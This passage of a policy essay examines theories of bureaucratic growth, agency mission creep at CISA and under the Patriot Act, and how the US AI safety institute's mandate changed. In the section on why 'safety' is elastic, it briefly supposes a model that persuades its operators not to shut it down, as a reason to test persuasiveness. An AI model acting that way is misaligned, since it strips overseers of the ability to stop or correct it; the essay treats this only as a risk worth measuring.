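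Other tests went against his theory. A head who maximizes his budget should never produce so much that cutting output would bring in more money. Economists can check this by estimating the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity a buyer wants falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. At an elasticity below one, producing less would raise the total budget. Conybeare cites a survey of three studies, mostly of local government, in which only 6 of 19 estimates were above one, so most of these bureaus were producing more than a budget maximizer would. Local voters and councils may know more about costs than Congress does, so the result does not settle the question for national agencies. Studies that find public suppliers less efficient than private firms don't settle it either, because a bureau can be too large without being inefficient, like the one in the worked example.

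Miller and Moe think the passive legislature is the weakest assumption in Niskanen's model. Legislators in the model reveal the most they would pay for each amount of a service and then let the bureau choose the amount, which no sensible buyer does. Niskanen explained this by saying that agencies answer to committees whose members want more of the service than other legislators do. A farm committee, for instance, attracts members from farming districts. But Miller and Moe note that the appropriations committees had a reputation for frugality, and that if enthusiastic committees do cause overspending, much of the blame belongs to how the legislature organizes itself.

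One model keeps Niskanen's equations but has the bureau bargain with a committee that represents the whole legislature. The committee pays a fixed price for each unit of work. It can announce how much it would buy at each price and then ask the bureau what the work costs, or keep quiet and make the bureau commit first. In the second case, the bureau's head does not know what the committee would accept. At any given price, his best hope of a large budget is to promise as much work as that price will cover, which reveals his true average cost.

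The numbers from the worked example give these results in Miller and Moe's formulas, with a profit-making contractor for comparison.

| Supplier and bargaining | Output | Payment | Worth to the legislature | Legislature's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen's bureau | 30 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Bureau, committee speaks first | 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Bureau, committee keeps quiet | 15 | 825 | 1,275 | 450 |
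| Contractor, committee speaks first | 10 | 800 | 900 | 100 |
| Contractor, committee keeps quiet | 10 | 600 | 900 | 300 |

The same budget-maximizing official produces 30 units, 20 or the efficient 15, depending on how the legislature buys. A contractor produces too little and keeps part of the payment as profit, which weakens the case for privatization that many readers drew from Niskanen. Real committees can rarely hide their preferences as completely as the third row requires, since their members give speeches and run for re-election. But they can also learn about costs from sources such as auditors and former officials, which the model leaves out.

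Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued in 1983 that Congress controls agencies more than it appears to. They studied the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and antitrust agency, which brought ambitious cases against whole industries during the 1970s. At the end of the decade Congress held hostile hearings and cut back the Commission's powers, and many observers concluded that legislators had finally restrained an agency that had been acting outside their control. Weingast and Moran pointed to turnover on the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the Commission. The earlier members had encouraged its activism, but most of them left in the later 1970s, and their replacements disliked it. On this reading, the Commission had been doing what its earlier overseers wanted.

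They added that a lack of hearings does not prove neglect, because an agency head who expects punishment may comply in advance. This is plausible but makes control hard to observe. A commissioner who agrees with the subcommittee behaves just like one who obeys it, so a match between their views does not prove control. Still, the change in the subcommittee's membership fits the timing of the crackdown on the Federal Trade Commission better than a sudden discovery that the agency was out of control.

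### What officials want instead

In 1974 Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger assumed that the head of a bureau maximizes its discretionary budget, the part left after paying the minimum cost of its work, instead of its total budget. He cannot enjoy money that he must spend on inspections, but he can use the remainder for extra staff, travel or projects he likes. In the worked example the discretionary budget is B − C, or 60Q − 2Q², which is largest when Q is 15. The head now chooses the efficient output, but the public overpays for it if he can still extract everything the legislature is willing to pay. He then receives 1,275, spends 825 on the work and keeps 450 for his own purposes.

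Niskanen accepted the change and gave up the 1971 version of his model, so that version is not settled theory. His 1975 revision corrected his earlier assumption and made the discretionary budget the official's goal, according to adambrown.info's notes, *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*. Niskanen (1996), in *Пересмотр*, the Russian translation of his reassessment, called his book's general approach clearly incomplete, though he was proud that it had inspired privatization by American states and by Margaret Thatcher's government.

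*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects essays by political scientists on what officials do and say, and the evidence gives Niskanen mixed support. Officials commonly ask for larger budgets, but it is much less clear that they gain personally from getting them or that they can make legislators agree. Officials may also ask for more than they need because they expect a cut, so a large request is weaker evidence of what they want than it seems.

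Julie Dolan's survey findings are even further from Niskanen's model. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) surveyed members of the Senior Executive Service, the top career and appointed managers of the American government. According to a summary by CronoDAS, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, they preferred less public spending than the general public did, even on the subjects their own departments handled. Managers' survey answers may differ from their budget requests, but if officials were as single-minded as the 1971 model assumes, one would expect some sign of it in their opinions.

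Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, also assumed that officials are self-interested, but in his bureau-shaping model, published in 1991, he argued that senior officials care most about the status and quality of their work. They would rather advise ministers from a small office near the centre of government than manage thousands of clerks. Most of a large department's money is paid out in pensions or contracts and does little for the people at the top. Senior officials may therefore accept budget cuts, and may hand routine work to another body or a contractor.

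Britain offered a good test of Dunleavy's model, because from 1988 the government moved much routine administration into separate organizations called Next Steps agencies. For *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments. The researchers thought the model a significant advance on budget maximization but found that much of it did not fit. Politicians had done more than officials to create the agencies. Some officials liked management, and many did not separate it from policy, because making policy was one of the hardest things they had to manage. The reforms also left senior officials with more management to do, which is the opposite of what bureau-shapers were supposed to achieve.

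Interviews can mislead, because people may not remember or admit why they acted. Marsh and colleagues repeat a remark attributed to Milton Friedman, that asking businessmen to explain their decisions is like asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. Marsh and colleagues' sample also over-represented the highest grades of officials, but this matters less than usual because Dunleavy thought those officials were best able to reshape their departments.

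In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, James Q. Wilson argued that agencies value autonomy more than money. He defined autonomy as having a territory that no rival disputes and a task that outsiders support. He found that agency heads often turn down work that would bring in staff and funds but threaten their autonomy. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover long kept the bureau out of narcotics enforcement, which would have exposed his agents to bribes. Wilson's advice to executives who want autonomy includes avoiding tasks that differ greatly from the agency's core work or that would make enemies of part of the public.

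But Wilson also advises agency heads to look for tasks that nobody else performs. An agency head who follows that rule will expand, especially in a new field where much of the work is unclaimed. Wilson's evidence counts against the idea that agencies accept any task that comes with money, but it is consistent with gradual expansion into neighbouring work. Because he relied on cases instead of a count, his evidence doesn't show how often agencies refuse.

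### Whether agencies die

If officials can protect their agencies as well as Niskanen supposed, few agencies should close. The usual evidence that few do is Kaufman (1976), *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, a short study of American federal bodies. Kaufman headed his opening chapter "Maybe Yes, Maybe No", but the libertarian magazine Reason, in *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, took his answer to be yes. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted again and got a very different result.

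| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Those in executive departments in 1923, followed to 1973 | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 |
| Deaths | 27, about 15 per cent | 251, about 59 per cent |
| What counts as a death | The boundary around the group has disappeared | The government abolished the agency, or changed its name, location and functions |

Lewis gives the rate as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

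Much of the difference comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He compared a list for 1923 with a list for 1973, so an agency created in 1933 and closed in 1943 appeared on neither. Agencies on the 1923 list had already survived their early years, and any that had failed before then were not counted. He also left out bodies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure. Lewis followed agencies from the year they were created, so he counted those that closed within a few years.

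Measured death rates also depend on how death is defined. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, suggest that Kaufman may have been somewhat conservative, while Lewis's criteria may have raised his death rate. Lewis counts a reorganization as a death even if it moves the same people to a new building, with a new name and changed duties. The same caution applies to Glor's (2013) review of organizational mortality studies, which found the highest average death rates in the American federal government, above those of private firms.

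For someone worried about state power, whether an agency's functions survive matters more than whether the agency does. Lewis accepts that when the government abolishes an agency, it usually transfers the functions elsewhere. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, but created the Surface Transportation Board to do its remaining work. It closed the Bureau of Mines the same year and ended most of the bureau's work, which seems to be the less common outcome. The rate at which Lewis finds agencies are abolished is therefore good evidence that officials cannot always save their agencies, but weak evidence that government gives up powers.

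Lewis then examined what affected the hazard rate, the chance that an agency still alive at the start of a year will close during it. The hazard was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as it was under divided government. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. War raised the hazard to around two and a half times its peacetime level, because presidents reshuffle agencies to mobilize. The wartime growth of government that Higgs describes can therefore occur while many individual agencies are closing.

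Politicians still have reasons to leave an agency alone. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that terminating an agency is irreversible and replacing it is expensive. A legislator who is only disappointed with an agency may therefore wait, and the agency would then look more popular than it is.

One argument for expecting mission creep is that an agency must find new purposes to survive. Kuipers and colleagues tested this on 142 independent American agencies and found that fundamental changes, in which an agency rethinks its goals and how to reach them, had no significant effect on survival. Agency heads may still pursue new missions because they believe this will save their agencies, but it does not seem to work reliably.

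### A small body of AI testers

The rival theories make different predictions about an office that tests AI models, has at most a few hundred employees, and competes for staff with companies that pay much more. In this case, the output Q is the number and depth of the office's tests.

| Theory | Size | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Niskanen, 1971 | Too many tests, at the lowest possible cost | More of the same tests, and new subjects if they bring money |
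| Migué and Bélanger | A reasonable number of tests at an inflated cost | Projects that the staff enjoy |
| Weingast and Moran | Whatever its overseers want | A change when the overseers change |
| Dunleavy | Small, with routine work passed to others | Research and advice to ministers |
| Wilson | Some growth where no rival exists | Neighbouring technical work, but not tasks that make enemies |

Niskanen assumed that a bureau knows more about its costs than the legislature does. This fits an AI safety agency well, because few legislators can judge whether it takes three chemists or thirty to test if a model can help make nerve agents. His assumption that the bureau is a monopoly fits less well. Developers test their own models, and universities and private evaluators do similar work, so a legislative committee can compare the agency's work with theirs.

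High industry pay makes each additional tester expensive, since the office must attract people who have better and better alternatives, and this raises d in the model. If d were 5 instead of 1 in the worked example, the efficient output would be 5 and the bureau would choose 10, with a budget of 900 instead of 2,100. Expensive staff would keep the office small, but it would still be twice the efficient size. A flat budget is therefore not enough to refute Niskanen. A critic would also have to show that the office's last tests were worth their cost, and nobody has a good measure of that. The American institute's budget has stayed small while the British institute has grown considerably, and the model could be consistent with either.

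A head or researcher who takes a government job for less than a company would offer is probably not there mainly for the salary. Curiosity, access to unreleased models and a wish to prevent disasters are likelier motives, so Dunleavy's account seems to fit better than the 1971 model. On that account, testers will be glad to avoid handling complaints about chatbots or processing licence applications. But these motives can also widen an agency's work. A researcher who finds an interesting problem outside the mandate has good reason to work on it, and a manager who fears losing him may let him. The resulting creep would probably be towards new technical problems, well away from industrial policy.

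The office would find work on political speech unattractive for Wilson's reasons. Whatever it concluded about a model's political bias, much of the public would object, and the developers who share their models voluntarily might stop. Testing for cyberattacks on power grids would be much more tempting, because it is close to the existing work and few people would object to it. If the theory is right, the office's own staff are less likely to start work on speech than critics fear, though they may well keep adding new kinds of catastrophe to test for.

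The possibility of a better-paid job also creates a risk of capture, because a tester who expects to work for a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it this year. On the other hand, that possibility makes it easier for him to resign if a minister turns the office to a purpose he dislikes. This gives the staff some bargaining power, but only while the minister wants them to stay. A minister who cares more about the new purpose than about the quality of the tests can let them leave and hire people who agree with him.

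## How security agencies take on new tasks

Officials may want new work for their agency, but somebody still has to find a way to claim it. There are four common ways. Officials can interpret a broad word in the mandate more broadly, or use a tool that the law gave them for one purpose for a different one. Legislators can add tasks to a bill to win the votes it needs to pass. And an agency that achieves its goal can look for a new one instead of closing. People who expect AI safety to turn into speech control mostly fear the first of these, and their best example is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that helps defend computer networks.

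### From voting machines to false claims

Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition does not list industries, so officials have to decide what qualifies.

The Department of Homeland Security did not declare elections critical infrastructure until January 2017, shortly before Donald Trump took office. ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* describes how Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election. A troll farm ran thousands of social media accounts that posed as Americans, and prosecutors later charged a dozen Russian military officers over the hacking of Democratic Party organizations and Hillary Clinton's campaign. The declaration put polling places and voting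 technology under the protection of one of the department's offices, which became CISA under a law Trump signed in 2018.

The new agency's purpose was technical. Its staff tried to break into states' election systems to find weaknesses, rehearsed emergencies with local officials, and paid for sensors to detect intruders on election networks.

An agency guarding elections had reason to worry about Russia's troll farm as well as its hackers, and in 2018 the Department of Homeland Security set up a small team on foreign influence. A post giving the wrong polling date can stop someone from voting, just as a broken machine can. State and local officials who saw such posts sent them to CISA, whose staff forwarded them to the platforms, a practice called "switchboarding". In January 2021 the agency widened the team's remit from foreign influence to misinformation from any source. That November its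 director, Jen Easterly, told a conference that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure" and that the public needed to become more resilient to false information.

Each step was small, and most were defensible on their own, but by the end "infrastructure" included what people believe. That made the category harder to limit, because an engineer can say whether a server belongs to an election system, while almost any belief about banks, vaccines or war affects something vital.

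The pressure to expand came more from election officials and the agency itself than from Congress. The forwarding also began under a president who had publicly played down Russia's interference. Both facts fit the public-choice prediction of creep from inside much better than Weingast and Moran's account, in which agencies do what their overseers want. They also fit poorly with Wilson's expectation that agencies avoid work that makes enemies of part of the public. CISA's leaders may not have expected to make enemies, because stopping Russian trolls sounded uncontroversial and the work shifted only gradually towards Americans' own posts. AI testers' reluctance to touch political speech is therefore a weaker safeguard than Wilson's theory suggests.

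### The charge of censorship

In June 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, published a report called *The Weaponization of CISA*. Fox News' *Democrats tried to censor Big Tech censorship testimony* quotes the report's main charges, that CISA had expanded its mission to surveil Americans' speech, worked with technology companies and government-funded groups to "censor by proxy", and tried to hide what it was doing. The charge of censorship also appealed to some on the left, including the socialist magazine MR Online, which repeated the committee's claim that CISA had "metastasized" into the centre of federal censorship online.

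According to a list of findings reproduced by Wichita State University, after opponents sued, CISA moved the work to a non-profit it funded and removed references to the work from its website. Members of CISA's advisory committee had worried that it was "only a matter of time before someone realizes we exist".

CISA replied that it had never censored anyone or helped others to do so. It had no power to remove posts, and the platforms decided what to do under their own rules. Its emails to them included a notice that the Department of Homeland Security made no recommendation and would not reward or punish a company for its decision. The notice reduces the pressure on a platform, but probably does not remove it when the email comes from that department.

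The committee's documents are good evidence that the agency's work had spread, and weaker evidence that it censored people. Signs of concealment suggest that officials expected the public to object, but don't show that they coerced a platform. Mission creep does not require coercion, however, and Congress had set up the agency to protect systems, while some of its staff were handling complaints about whether statements were true.

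Two states and five social media users had meanwhile sued officials at several agencies. A district court ordered the government to stop pressing platforms, and an appeals court largely upheld the order in 2023, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Murthy v. Missouri*. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the case by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion found no "concrete link" between the restrictions they complained of and what officials had done, according to Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. The Court did not decide whether the officials, including those at CISA, had violated the First Amendment.

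Proving such a link would be even harder with an AI model. Someone whose post disappears at least knows that it is gone. If a testing institute privately persuaded a developer to make its model avoid a subject, a user would see only an unhelpful answer, with no way to find out why. Courts are a poor check on this kind of influence. Requiring the institute to publish every request it makes to a developer would probably work better.

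### The withdrawal and its cost

A CISA official testified in the lawsuit that the agency did not forward posts for the 2022 midterm elections, so that part of the work had stopped before the committee's report and the Supreme Court's ruling. The rest ended after Trump returned to office. Kristi Noem, his choice to run the department, told senators in January 2025 that CISA had strayed far from its mission, and within weeks the department put employees who worked on misinformation on leave.

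The cuts to CISA went well beyond its work on misinformation. ProPublica reports that the administration laid off or pushed out more than 1,000 employees, about a third of the agency, and that several states received no help during the most critical planning for the 2026 midterms. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that CISA also stopped paying for the centre through which election offices shared warnings about attacks.

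The administration then tried to restore some of what it had cut. In July, *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* (Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez, 2026) reported that CISA was reassigning its remaining staff to work with the states, while a CISA official told congressional staff that the agency was too depleted to give its normal help. On 24 September, CISA published a plan that offered free services such as scans for weaknesses in election systems. The new Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, announced that the agency had "returned to its core mission" (*Election Infrastructure Security Plan*, Tulsa Today, 2026). On the eve of the November election, however, The New York Times expected the agency to be "largely absent" on election day (quoted in *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, Political Wire, 2026).

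The original work was still needed. According to CISA's own plan, attackers tried to break into voter registration databases in all fifty states over the past decade, at least twenty of them successfully. If the misinformation work helped cause the cuts, mission creep harmed the work the agency was created to do. How much it contributed is uncertain, because Trump had other grievances. He had dismissed CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020, after the agency contradicted his claims of election fraud.

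Political appointees also tried to redirect CISA's staff. Two former officials told ProPublica that in 2025 the appointees asked the agency to obtain a voting machine secretly, hack it and report the results for the White House, without telling the manufacturer about any flaws. Employees feared that someone would use the findings to discredit an election. They replied that the task was impossible, partly because the people who could have done it had just lost their jobs, and the appointees eventually gave up.

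An AI testing institute has several of the features that made CISA vulnerable. It works privately with companies that have their own content rules, and it can influence them without the power to give orders. It also depends on trust. Some state officials told ProPublica that they would no longer share information with CISA because the administration had declassified sensitive material that states had provided. Developers who give an institute access to their unreleased models could also stop sharing them, and the institute would then be unable to test those models for weapons risks or anything else.

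CISA had thousands of election officials asking it to pass on complaints. An AI testing institute has no comparable group of outside officials who need it to handle speech, although politicians could create that demand.

### Secret searches for drugs

An agency's power can spread to new uses even when its mission doesn't change. Police who search a home normally leave a copy of the warrant, so the occupant knows about the search and can challenge it. Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, allows federal officers to search first and tell the occupant later.

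Delayed-notice warrants, better known as "sneak and peek" warrants, let officers carry out a search before telling the person affected. To get one, an officer must persuade a judge that immediate notice could have a harmful result, such as a suspect fleeing or destroying evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021), the warrant must normally forbid officers to take anything, and they must give notice within 30 days unless a judge extends the deadline.

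The Department of Justice promoted the Act as a set of tools to "detect and prevent terrorism". The federal courts publish annual counts of requests for delayed-notice search warrants, by type of crime. The figures below for 2007 come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*, those for 2016 from a later edition, and those for 2023 from the office's *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. The 2020 figures come from the Congressional Research Service and count warrants issued. The others count requests, but judges refused fewer than one in two hundred.

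| Fiscal year | Warrants | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 419 | 300 (72%) | 6 (1.4%) |
| 2016 | 9,191 | 7,059 (77%) | 66 (0.7%) |
| 2020 | close to 20,000 | over 70% | fewer than 250 (about 1%) |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 72% | no more than 5% |

The upper limit for terrorism in 2023 follows from the ranking of offences, in which weapons cases came third with 5 per cent.

The total rose about fortyfold between 2007 and 2023, but the number of secret searches of homes may have risen much less. Witmer-Rich (2014), in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches*, points out that the counts probably mix searches of buildings with satellite tracking, phone location and email collection. Some of these may appear more often only because officers have changed how they get permission. The totals therefore cannot show how often officers secretly enter homes, but they are better evidence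 that officers are overwhelmingly investigating drugs.

Terrorism already accounted for only about one in a hundred warrants in 2007. Drug cases dominated from the first full year of reporting, so the courts' figures do not show a counter-terrorism tool gradually being extended to drug enforcement. Section 213 has always covered evidence of any federal crime. Federal courts were also ruling on secret searches before 2001, and the two leading appeals cases that the Congressional Research Service describes both involved suspected methamphetamine production.

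Supporters of the section, including Senator Orrin Hatch, said in 2001 that it only put existing practice into law. Witmer-Rich objects that Congress chose the less demanding of at least two standards courts had been using. EFF, the digital-rights group, argues that the section turned a fairly rare practice into standard procedure. All three could be right, since a clear statute makes an existing practice easier to use. In 2005 Representative Howard Coble, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on crime, still defended the section on the ground that officers seldom used it. His figure was 61 delayed-notice warrants out of 32,000, or about 0.2 per cent (Washington Times, 2005).

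Officials used the power within its text, contrary to the most common reading of the case. Congress had placed a general police power in a law that its supporters presented as a response to terrorism, and the crisis helped to pass a power that law enforcement could use every day. The lesson for an emergency AI law is to check whether each clause applies only to the emergency.

Section 213 authorizes searches of people's property. A testing institute has no comparable power, but its tools can still serve other purposes. Defenders can use a test of how well a model finds weaknesses in software to learn what to expect from criminals, and an intelligence agency can use the same test to learn which model would be most useful for attacking another country's networks. This seems more likely than reuse involving political speech, because the people who want the results already work for the government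 and the test needs no changes.

### Expiry dates

Section 213 is permanent, but Congress put an expiry date on section 215 of the same Act. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that section 215 let the government demand "any tangible thing" in foreign intelligence investigations and lowered the standard for getting a court order. In 2013 news reports revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The law required records to be relevant to an investigation, but officials read "relevant" so broadly that it covered the calls of people nobody suspected of anything.

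In 2015, Congress restricted the collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act but kept the section itself. It had renewed the power several times, most recently until 15 March 2020 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). That spring, the House and the Senate passed different versions of another renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and the power lapsed. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed it as expired.

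A power with an expiry date lapses if legislators cannot agree to renew it. Congress keeps section 213 by doing nothing, whereas it could keep section 215 only by assembling a new majority each time. In the voting model that Beetsma and colleagues used to explain post-war taxes, what would happen without an agreement determined the outcome.

This comparison suggests that the expiry date mattered, but other factors could also explain the difference. Section 215 was temporary, yet it lasted more than eighteen years and ended only after a leak had made it notorious and the president had turned against renewing it. It affected almost everyone with a telephone, while section 213 mostly affects suspected drug dealers, who have few defenders in Congress. Even after section 215 expired, investigators could keep using it in cases that had begun before the deadline.

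Congress narrowed section 213 slightly in its 2005 renewal law. Officers could no longer justify secrecy by saying that notice would delay a trial, and the law set a 90-day guideline for extensions of the notice period. It also required the annual counts, which have not slowed the growth, but without them outsiders would have little idea how rarely officers use the power against terrorism.

### Tasks added to win votes

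Legislators can widen an agency's mission before it opens. Suppose a bill to create an AI testing office has 48 supporters in a chamber of 100 and needs 51. Two members offer their votes if the office also studies job losses, and two more if it checks hiring software for discrimination. The sponsors agree because the office's budget will cover the extra tasks, and the bill passes with 52 votes. The office now has three tasks, although its future head had no part in the deal.

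The 2008 bank rescue shows how quickly a bill can grow this way. The House of Representatives rejected it in September by 228 votes to 205. The Senate then added tax breaks and a rule on insurance for mental illness, and temporarily raised the limit on federally insured bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000. The House passed the enlarged bill four days after rejecting the original, though falling share prices probably changed some votes as well. Congress made the higher deposit limit permanent in 2010.

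Such tasks are part of the mandate, not mission creep, but they are harder to remove than tasks officials claimed for themselves, because removing them takes another vote and each has a sponsor who wanted it. A statute would protect an AI institute from a new president's orders and, on Lewis's evidence, make it less likely to close. But to get a statute through Congress, the institute's supporters would have to bargain with members who want it to do something else.

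### After polio

Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. It was then named the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, and it recruited volunteers across the country. In 1954, 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in a trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine. The government licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, and new cases fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful.

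The March of Dimes foundation could have closed once there was a polio vaccine. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes how the researcher David Sills studied its volunteers in a 1957 book, when the foundation had to decide what to do with them. In July 1958 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced a new mission on birth defects. According to the March of Dimes, he had been preparing the move for five years, so he began about two years before the government licensed the polio vaccine.

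The change nearly failed. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* reports that the foundation at first broadened its work too far and lost donations, volunteers and public support. It recovered after concentrating on birth defects. The foundation's leaders pushed to continue, and the public limited that push by withholding money and time.

Few people would call this outcome an abuse, since sick children benefited and giving was voluntary. A government agency that changes its goal is funded by taxpayers, who cannot stop paying if they dislike the new one. Only the legislature can refuse the money on their behalf. The American atomic bomb programme, which continued after the German threat that had justified it had ended, is a closer parallel for a state body.

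The March of Dimes took up a new goal after vaccines brought polio under control. An AI testing institute is unlikely to need a new goal soon, because developers keep releasing more capable models and its testing starts again with each one. There is also no agreed measure of when AI is safe enough, whereas a polio charity can count cases.

### Why "safety" is an elastic word

Aviation regulators can define safety fairly precisely because aircraft harm people mainly by crashing. A language model produces text, which can do harm in many more ways. It might explain how to make a nerve agent, write code that disables a hospital, encourage a suicidal teenager, repeat a racial slur or give voters the wrong polling date. Calling any of these unsafe is ordinary English, so an official can extend "AI safety" from the first to the last without misusing the term.

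An AI safety agency's testing method doesn't limit which risks it can take on. An agency that tests models for risks involving nerve agents would need new questions and a new scoring guide to test for election fraud, but it could keep much of the same software. By contrast, an aircraft inspector who wanted to regulate what passengers said on board would have to do a completely different job.

A chemist can check whether a recipe for a poison would work, and another chemist will usually agree. But someone who scores an answer about immigration for bias must first decide what an unbiased answer would be, and people with different politics will disagree about that. The institute would need a different kind of expert to score bias, so outsiders can treat its hiring as a warning sign. If a weapons-testing office starts to recruit specialists in political communication, it has probably changed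 its subject, regardless of its mandate.

Replacing "safety" with a narrower word offers limited protection against mission creep, since CISA's work expanded even with both "security" and "infrastructure" in its name. The hardest case for an AI institute is persuasion. A model that could talk its operators out of shutting it down would be difficult to control, so testers concerned with catastrophe have good reason to measure persuasiveness. If they ran the same test on voters instead of operators, they would be studying political influence. They could make that change in good faith, much as CISA moved from working on Russian hacking to working on Americans' online posts.

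A mandate could instead list the outcomes that matter, such as mass deaths or a model that its operators cannot shut down, and require the institute to explain publicly how each new test relates to one of them. The institute could easily justify tests on nerve agents but not tests for slurs. The case for testing persuasion would remain debatable, and the institute would have to make it before starting the work.

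## How elected officials changed the American institute's purpose

No statute lists the risks that the American institute may study. President Biden's Commerce Department created it in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that develops measurement standards. A Commerce Secretary can rewrite its mandate without asking Congress. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has since appropriated money for the institute but has never authorized it. An appropriation funds an office for a year, while an authorization is a law that establishes the office and gives it duties.

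### Three names and two mandates

The department's founding announcement said the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could study new risks and "address known impacts". That last phrase could cover almost anything, including discrimination by hiring software. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In May the institute published a strategic vision based on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. That year it described its subject as "the spectrum of risks", including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

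Lutnick replaced this mandate in June 2025, when he renamed the institute CAISI. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reproduces part of his department's announcement, which followed the complaint about censorship with an assurance that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had never issued a mandatory standard, and the announcement gave no example of speech the institute had suppressed.

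Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* quotes the opening sentence of the new mandate, which makes the institute "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's current duties, most of which concern security. Staff write guidelines, help industry with voluntary standards, and test models under voluntary agreements with developers. They look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in American adversaries' systems, and they coordinate with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. When they test for national security threats, they are to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

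The remaining duties concern competition. The institute compares American systems with foreign ones, tracks who is adopting the foreign systems, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

Lutnick dropped individual rights and content authentication from the institute's mandate and added trade and rivalry with China. Loss of control, the most extreme of the original fears, is not among the examples of demonstrable risks, but the examples are introduced by "such as", so the mandate could still cover it.

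The institute's third name, CAISSI, came from the president. In *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order of 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, the order commits the executive branch to "not acknowledge" the older term. By the following afternoon, NIST had changed the title of its general guide to artificial intelligence, a web page created in 2017, to *Super intelligence*.

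MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. It therefore includes programs that recommend films, whereas people who write about existential risk use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The institute's duties stayed the same apart from the abbreviation. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. A new definition could matter more than the new name, because it would change what the institute may test without altering its list of duties.

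### Speech and bias

Critics of the first institute expected it to police bias and misinformation, and Biden had given them some reason to. At the start of his October 2023 executive order, he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, lists control of harmful bias as one characteristic of a trustworthy system. The institute's broad 2023 mandate would have covered work on these subjects.

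The institute's testers seem to have done little work on political content. The reports they published in late 2024, on pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. A private request to a developer about political content could have gone unnoticed, but Lutnick gave no example of one.

The Trump administration then issued instructions about political content. In March 2025, Wired reported one in a revised research agreement for members of the institute's consortium, which included several hundred companies, universities and other organizations. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, contained two more, which NIST (2026) quoted in a presentation to its advisory committee. Trump signed an order against "woke AI" on the day the plan came out. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes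 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes the order as a ban on federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

| Instruction | What the administration wanted | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium agreement, March 2025 | Less "ideological bias" in models, with fairness and AI safety dropped from the text | Outside researchers |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No references to misinformation, diversity or climate change in the risk framework | NIST |
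| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | The institute |
| "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | Truthful and politically neutral models in government | Agencies that buy AI |

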